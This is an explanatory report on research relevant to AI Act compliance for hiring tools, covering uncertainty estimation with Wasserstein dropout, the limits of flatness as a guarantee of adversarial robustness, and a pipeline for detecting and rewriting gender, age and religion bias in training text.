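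The two models had the same type of match, such as exact or partial, in 74% of cases, but when both matched partially, they could have highlighted different words. Some highlights were also questionable as reasons. For high blood pressure, a model sometimes highlighted a drug as well as the condition, although doctors can prescribe the same drug for other illnesses. Beckh and colleagues used an attribution method that had scored best for faithfulness in earlier work, but their own study tested only plausibility. A hiring tool could likewise highlight exactly the words a recruiter would choose and still base its rating on something else in the CV.

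### Uncertainty from random sub-networks

Even a faithful explanation does not show how far the prediction may be wrong. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which is high where the model had no training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data. An example of aleatoric uncertainty is that two people with identical CVs may perform differently in the same job.

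*Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for estimating aleatoric uncertainty in models that predict numbers. The researchers worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, the University of Bonn and Ruhr University Bochum, and none listed a Lamarr affiliation. Their method builds on dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, leaving a slightly different sub-network each time. It uses the spread of the sub-networks' predictions as the uncertainty estimate.

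The older Monte Carlo dropout trains every sub-network towards the same target. If μ is the average prediction, σ the spread and y the correct value, training minimises on average:

(μ − y)² + σ²

This penalises any spread, even where the data are noisy. Wasserstein dropout replaces the second term:

(μ − y)² + [σ − √((μ − y)² + σ²)]²

The new term comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. Suppose the average prediction is wrong by 3. With the older formula, the penalty is 9 if the sub-networks all agree and 25 if their spread is 4, so training rewards false confidence. With the new one, the penalty is 18 if they agree and 10 if their spread is 4, so training favours a spread close to the size of the error. Training also discourages a very large spread, because it estimates the average from only five sub-networks at a time,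 and five widely scattered predictions rarely average out close to the target.

Sicking and colleagues compared the method with eight others on 14 data sets. They also tested the methods on shifted data, for instance by training on the lower 90% of target values and testing on the highest 10%. The table shows three of the methods. Calibration error measures how far the stated uncertainty departs from the actual errors. Lower is better in every column.

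| Method | Prediction error | Calibration error | Calibration error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.412 | 0.788 | 0.923 |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 0.418 | 0.515 | 0.783 |
| Wasserstein dropout | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.763 |

Wasserstein dropout had the lowest calibration error of the nine methods, but it was only slightly better than the ensemble, and its estimates also became less reliable on shifted data. Its clearer advantage is that it rarely fails badly. On a score that heavily penalizes confident errors, the ensemble averaged 1,448 on shifted data, while Wasserstein dropout averaged 2.3. The two had similar medians, so a few very bad results explain most of the gap. Monte Carlo dropout also averaged 2.3.

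The researchers looked separately at the 1% of predictions whose stated uncertainty most understated the error. Wasserstein dropout did better on these than the two methods closest to it in calibration, but none of the three came near the ideal. A safety engineer would therefore still need a safeguard for predictions that are badly wrong and whose uncertainty estimates do not reflect it.

### Flat loss surfaces and robustness

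Adversarial examples, which Article 15 of the AI Act mentions, are inputs that an attacker designs to mislead a network. Many researchers have hoped that "flat" networks, whose loss hardly changes when their weights change slightly, would resist them.

The hope comes from linear models, which multiply an input by a weight, so raising the input by 1% has the same effect as raising the weight by 1%. If that change in the weight barely affects the loss, the same change in the input will barely affect it either. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* and found that it holds only close to a given input. Michael Kamp, a principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the institute, is the only author with a Lamarr affiliation. Nils Philipp Walter and Jilles Vreeken work at CISPA, a German research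 centre for information security, and Linara Adilova works at Ruhr University Bochum.

The researchers treat the last layer of a network as a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. They use a simplified form of a measure from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), which includes the size of the weights so that merely rescaling the layers does not change the result. For one input, they derived this formula for sharpness, the opposite of flatness:

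κ = ‖w‖² · Σ ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j) · Σ φ_i²

Here w stands for the last layer's weights, φ_i for the features, and ŷ_j for the probability that the model gives to class j. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, so the same weights and features give a surface 25 times flatter in the second case. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a confident model's surface is equally flat whether its predictions are right or wrong.

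For a trained model, Walter and colleagues then proved a limit on how much the loss can rise when an input changes by at most δ:

increase in loss ≤ (L²/2r²) · κ · δ² + (k·m·L⁶/24r³) · δ³

L limits how much the earlier layers can magnify a change, r is a lower bound on the length of the feature vector, and k and m are the numbers of classes and features. Lower sharpness reduces the first term but not the second. Even a perfectly flat network therefore has a guarantee only within a limited distance, and the researchers do not intend the bound to be tight in practice.

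They tested the theory on several image classifiers and report mainly on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They varied the sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors make the model more confident and the surface flatter. They then applied a weak attack that left the original model 90.33% accurate. With large factors, the loss barely rose as the attack proceeded, but on some images it then increased suddenly and sharply.

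This experiment confirms the local effect but also shows that it offers little protection. In the researchers' model, multiplying all the last layer's weights by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest. The flatter network therefore misclassifies exactly the same images as before, even though its loss looks more stable.

As a stronger adversarial attack altered an image, sharpness rose towards the boundary between two classes, where the model is least certain, and then fell almost to zero on the other side. The researchers call this flat region of confident errors the "Uncanny Valley". A tester who measured flatness only at the final image would mistake the error for a safe prediction.

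Flatness may still help in other ways. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), which had Lamarr funding, links it to generalisation, meaning good performance on new data. For robustness, Walter and colleagues call for new measures that separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the last layer. Their argument that the last layer determines the curvature of the whole network does not hold for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so it does not apply directly to a hiring tool that uses a transformer to read CVs.

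## Finding and removing bias in training text

A hiring tool that uses a language model to read CVs also depends on the text the model learned from. Much of this text comes from web pages, news reports and encyclopaedias, which mention some groups far more often than others and repeat stereotypes. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) present a pipeline, or chain of programs, that measures both problems in a text collection, deletes strongly stereotyped sentences and rewrites others. They designed it with the AI Act's rules on data in mind.

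Most of the 13 authors work at Fraunhofer IAIS, including Maximilian Poretschkin of the AI Assessment Catalog, and one works at Huawei. Four, including Rebekka Görge, also belong to the Lamarr Institute. In the programme of a September 2025 institute meeting, Rehof listed Görge's talk on bias and copyright in language models as one of two highlights from the Trustworthy AI area.

The researchers distinguish data bias from model bias because removing one may leave the other in place. For example, if a model has learned from earlier training that nurses are women, further training on balanced text may not change that. A program can measure data bias before training, but model bias appears only in what the trained model writes or decides.

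Görge and colleagues list 16 kinds of data bias, and their pipeline covers two of them, representation bias and explicit stereotypes. Representation bias means that a data set mentions some groups more than others. An explicit stereotype is a sentence that attributes expected traits or behaviour to a group. The pipeline does not address biased labels, such as recruiters' past judgements of who was qualified.

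### The Act's duties on data

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets data rules for high-risk systems, and these rules will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" such biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

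The article does not specify a measure of bias or set a limit on it. Görge and colleagues add that standards and codes of practice offer no concrete guidance for free text, and that existing fairness-testing software mostly handles tables or model outputs.

Providers of other AI systems have no such duties. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows them to use sensitive personal data to correct bias but does not oblige them to look for it. The European Union already gives providers of high-risk systems the same permission so that they can prepare before their duties begin.

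### Word lists and a score for representation

The pipeline needs a list of words for each group. A word qualifies only if it clearly refers to one group, so a list can include "bride" but not "nurse", which suggests a woman only by association. The criteria also exclude names and compounds such as "male developer".

GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, generated 300 candidate words in each of 15 runs. The researchers removed words that never occurred in a large reference text, and one of them checked a selection of the rest by hand. This left 142 of 324 gender pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt". "Manager" was removed because it can refer to anyone. The age lists contain 83 words for young people, 19 for middle-aged people and 81 for old people. The lists for five religions range from 18 words for Buddhism to 75 for Islam.

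After the check, the final age lists still include "minor", "primaries", "middle" and "ancient". The program matches words regardless of meaning, so it counts "a minor injury" as a mention of a young person, and the counts for age are therefore rough.

With these lists, the pipeline calculates a Demographic Representation score. It compares each group's share of the matched words with an equal share:

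DR = ½ · Σ |c_i/N − 1/M|

Here c_i is the number of words for group i, N is the total for all groups and M is the number of groups. Görge and colleagues applied the score to Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, news and English Wikipedia. It contains 235,461 female and 592,243 male terms, so the shares are 28.4% and 71.6%. Each is 21.6 percentage points away from one half, and the score is:

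DR = ½ · (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216

In other words, about 22% of the gendered terms, or roughly 178,000, would have to switch gender to make the shares equal.

The score is 0 when all groups have equal shares of the words and highest when one group has all of them. With M groups, that one group is then 1 − 1/M above its equal share and the others together are the same amount below theirs, so the maximum is 1 − 1/M. Görge and colleagues print 1/M instead. Both formulas give 0.5 for two groups, but the study's other scores exceed the printed maximum. Age, with three groups, scores 0.355 against a printed maximum of 0.333, and religion, with five groups, scores 0.409 against 0.2. Relative to the correct maximums of 0.667 and 0.8, Small Heap is about equally unbalanced for age and religion, at just over half the maximum for each.

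The score responds to a known change in the text. The gender score was 0.216 for Small Heap and 0.145 for a version that other researchers had made with neutral terms and the singular "they". Once the word list contained the 30 most frequent words per gender, adding more hardly changed the result. Longer lists are still useful for finding stereotypes, since the pipeline searches only sentences that contain a listed word.

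It is less clear whether equal shares are the right target. In Small Heap, 16,725 terms refer to Christianity and 377 to Buddhism, but a perfect score would require the same number for each of the five religions. No European country's population is divided equally among them, and the Act requires data that are representative for the system's purpose. Görge and colleagues note that users can replace the formula's equal shares with a population's actual shares. That would fit the Act's wording better, but they tested only equal shares.

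### Scoring stereotypes

A text can mention women and men equally often and still describe them very differently. To find stereotypes, the pipeline uses a method from *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025). The method looks for linguistic signs of stereotyping taken from a sociolinguistic framework.

One of their examples, "Women can't drive in the rain", contains a label for a group and a claim about that group. According to the framework, a stereotype is stronger if the label is a noun and covers a whole group, or if the claim describes a lasting trait. "She is aggressive" is a stronger sign of a stereotype than "she kicks him", which describes a single event.

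Two people labelled these signs in 100 stereotyped sentences about gender or race. The sentences came from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark by crowd workers. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with downloadable weights, then identified the signs with a mean accuracy of 81%. A linear formula turns them into a score:

score = β₀ + β₁A₁ + … + βₙAₙ

Each A records one sign, and each β is that sign's weight. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced an existing human ranking. People had made that ranking by comparing four sentences at a time and picking the most and least stereotyped.

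On 483 further sentences, the score differed from the human one by 0.07 on average, a fifth of the range of the human scores, which ran from about 0.35 to 0.7. Sentences with the same grammatical signs also get the same score, regardless of their content. For example, the claim that Black people seldom go out into nature and the claim that they are all thugs both scored 0.629. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not capture how harmful a stereotype is.

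The December pipeline therefore adds a sign for whether the claim is negative, neutral or positive. It also adds a first step that takes less compute, in which the small model Qwen-2.5-7B flags possible stereotypes. Llama-3.3-70B then labels the signs in the flagged sentences, and the pipeline deletes every sentence whose score exceeds a threshold.

Görge and colleagues tested this on 134 sentences from Small Heap. Flagging alone was right in 68.7% of cases, and flagging plus scoring in 79.9%. Human annotators had found stereotypes in only 31 of the sentences, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 77% of the time. The macro F1 score is more informative here because it gives equal weight to sentences with and without stereotypes. Adding scoring raised it from 65.6% to 72.0%, while the best of three existing tools reached 63.6%.

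Even 72.0% is probably optimistic, since the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on those same sentences. The best macro F1 score was 60.1% on another 150 sentences, which the first step had flagged in text about age.

Across all of Small Heap, the pipeline flagged 36,681 of about 556,000 relevant sentences and marked 15,645 for deletion. Some of these, such as "he's a muslim somali immigrant", were not stereotypes. Deleting such a sentence removes a mention of a minority without removing a stereotype.

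### Rewriting sentences

The last component evens out how often the groups are mentioned through counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps the group words in a sentence. For example, "She is a software developer" replaces "He is a software developer". The component only swaps words for the most-mentioned group with words for groups mentioned less often.

Görge and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Basic rewriting, which combines common features of earlier methods, changes each suitable sentence with a probability of 50% and picks the new word at random from the other group's list. Careful rewriting is their own method and has four steps:

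1. The program skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical keyword such as "president", "vote" or "died", where a swap could falsify facts.
2. It estimates how many sentences it has to change to reach equal shares.
3. A language model chooses the most natural replacement in 80% of cases, and the program picks one at random in the rest.
4. A language model checks the new sentence for grammar and factual sense, and the program keeps the original if the new sentence fails.

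| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Score before | Score after | Decisions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 190,000 (38%) | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 (16%) | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Basic | 18,000 (34%) | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 (2%) | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 6,100 (30%) | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
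| Religion | Careful | 1,200 (6%) | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, careful rewriting did better on both counts. The basic method's score also doesn't show that the imbalance changed direction, because the formula doesn't account for which group is ahead. About 178,000 swaps would have produced equality, but basic rewriting changed about 190,000 sentences, each with at least one male term. It almost certainly overshot and left a text in which about 62% of the gendered terms are female.

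For age and religion, developers have to choose between balance and accuracy. Careful rewriting lowered these scores by only 6 to 7%, while basic rewriting lowered them much further but produced mostly bad sentences. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use "he" or "she" whatever the topic, but usually mention age or religion only when it matters to the content. In one example, a writer complains that a baseball statistics system is "spoiling our children". Basic rewriting replaced "children" with "midlevels", and careful rewriting replaced it with "millennials".

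The last column comes from one person, who judged 100 sentences for each attribute. The margin of error is up to about ten percentage points, so the differences between the methods are too large to be chance. But a decision also counts as correct if the program rightly leaves a sentence unchanged. For age, careful rewriting changed only 2% of the sentences, so its 78% may mostly come from sentences it rightly left unchanged. Görge and colleagues write that the method exceeds 70% correctness, but it does not for religion.

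Some false sentences also pass the check. In a news report about a teacher who had lost a job at a Catholic school, careful rewriting changed "Catholic" to "Hindu". The new sentence is grammatical and plausible, and the language model receives only the two versions, so it is unlikely to detect the error.

### Does cleaner text make a fairer model?

To measure model bias, the researchers fine-tuned three existing models, training them further on new text. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. The test covered only gender bias.

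Many earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on debiased text with the same model before fine-tuning. Training on any new text changes how a model behaves, so this comparison can't separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Görge and colleagues therefore added a second baseline by fine-tuning each model on a similar amount of original text from Small Heap. A difference between the two fine-tuned models would then point to the debiasing.

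The table shows the results for the largest model on four standard bias tests. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same sentence about different groups. HONEST counts hurtful completions. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, and BBQ tests for stereotyped answers to questions that can't be answered from the given text.

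| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.147 | 0.641 | 0.112 |
| Original text | −1.16 | 0.124 | 0.603 | 0.016 |
| Basic rewriting | −1.41 | 0.117 | 0.631 | 0.056 |
| Careful rewriting | −1.55 | 0.121 | 0.625 | 0.077 |

Fine-tuning on carefully rewritten text improved the model's scores on all four tests, but fine-tuning on the original, biased text improved them more on RedditBias, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. On RedditBias, where a score closer to zero is better, the model went from −4.75 before fine-tuning to −1.55 with the rewritten text and −1.16 with the original.

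The smaller models show a similar pattern. Across the three models and four tests, fine-tuning on carefully rewritten text gave better results than no fine-tuning in 9 of 12 comparisons, but better results than fine-tuning on the original text in only 4. Many of the differences are small, and the study does not report how much results vary between training runs. The figures therefore do not show that debiasing made the models worse, but they show no consistent benefit either. In studies that did not also test fine-tuning on the original text, gains credited to debiasing may be ones that any fine-tuning would have produced.

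On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the largest model's score fell from 60.0% to 54.6% after training on carefully rewritten text. Görge and colleagues relate such losses to a known trade-off between fairness and performance. The fine-tuning itself is the likelier cause, because training on the original text, the second baseline, lowered the score further, to 53.6%.

The researchers also devised a simpler test. The model completes 20 openings such as "The nurse is a" or "The engineer is a" 100 times each, and a program counts the gendered words. Half of the jobs are stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. Converted from representation scores into percentages, the female share of those words was:

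| Model | Text for fine-tuning | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Carefully rewritten | 95% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Original | 72% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Carefully rewritten | 87% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 60% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Carefully rewritten | 74% | 47% |

Debiasing had a clear effect here. Both Llama models became nearly balanced for stereotypically male jobs. But all three models overcorrected and produced even more female words for jobs such as nurse and secretary, where female words already dominated.

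The gap between the two kinds of job measures the stereotype better than either column alone. It narrowed in all three models, from 40 to 27 percentage points in the largest. The link between job and gender therefore weakened, although the smallest model had little room to go above 95%. An average over all 20 jobs would have hidden both this improvement and the overcorrection.

The overcorrection probably comes from the one-way swaps. The pipeline changes men to women but never the reverse, so it adds female engineers but no male nurses. It can even change a male nurse to a woman, which removes an example that contradicts the stereotype. Görge and colleagues conclude that developers need to target the biases a model already has. For these jobs, that could mean swapping in both directions, but they did not test this.

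The study treats gender as male or female, uses only English text and examines one attribute at a time, so it would miss a bias that affects only older women, for example. The fine-tuning data contained about 19 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the models' original training data. Training a model from scratch on cleaned text might have a stronger effect, but it would cost far more. Görge and colleagues advise developers to start debiasing at that stage where they can and to add safeguards on the outputs. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's finished model cannot change the original training. Even if its own data satisfy Article 10, it still has to check whom the tool recommends.
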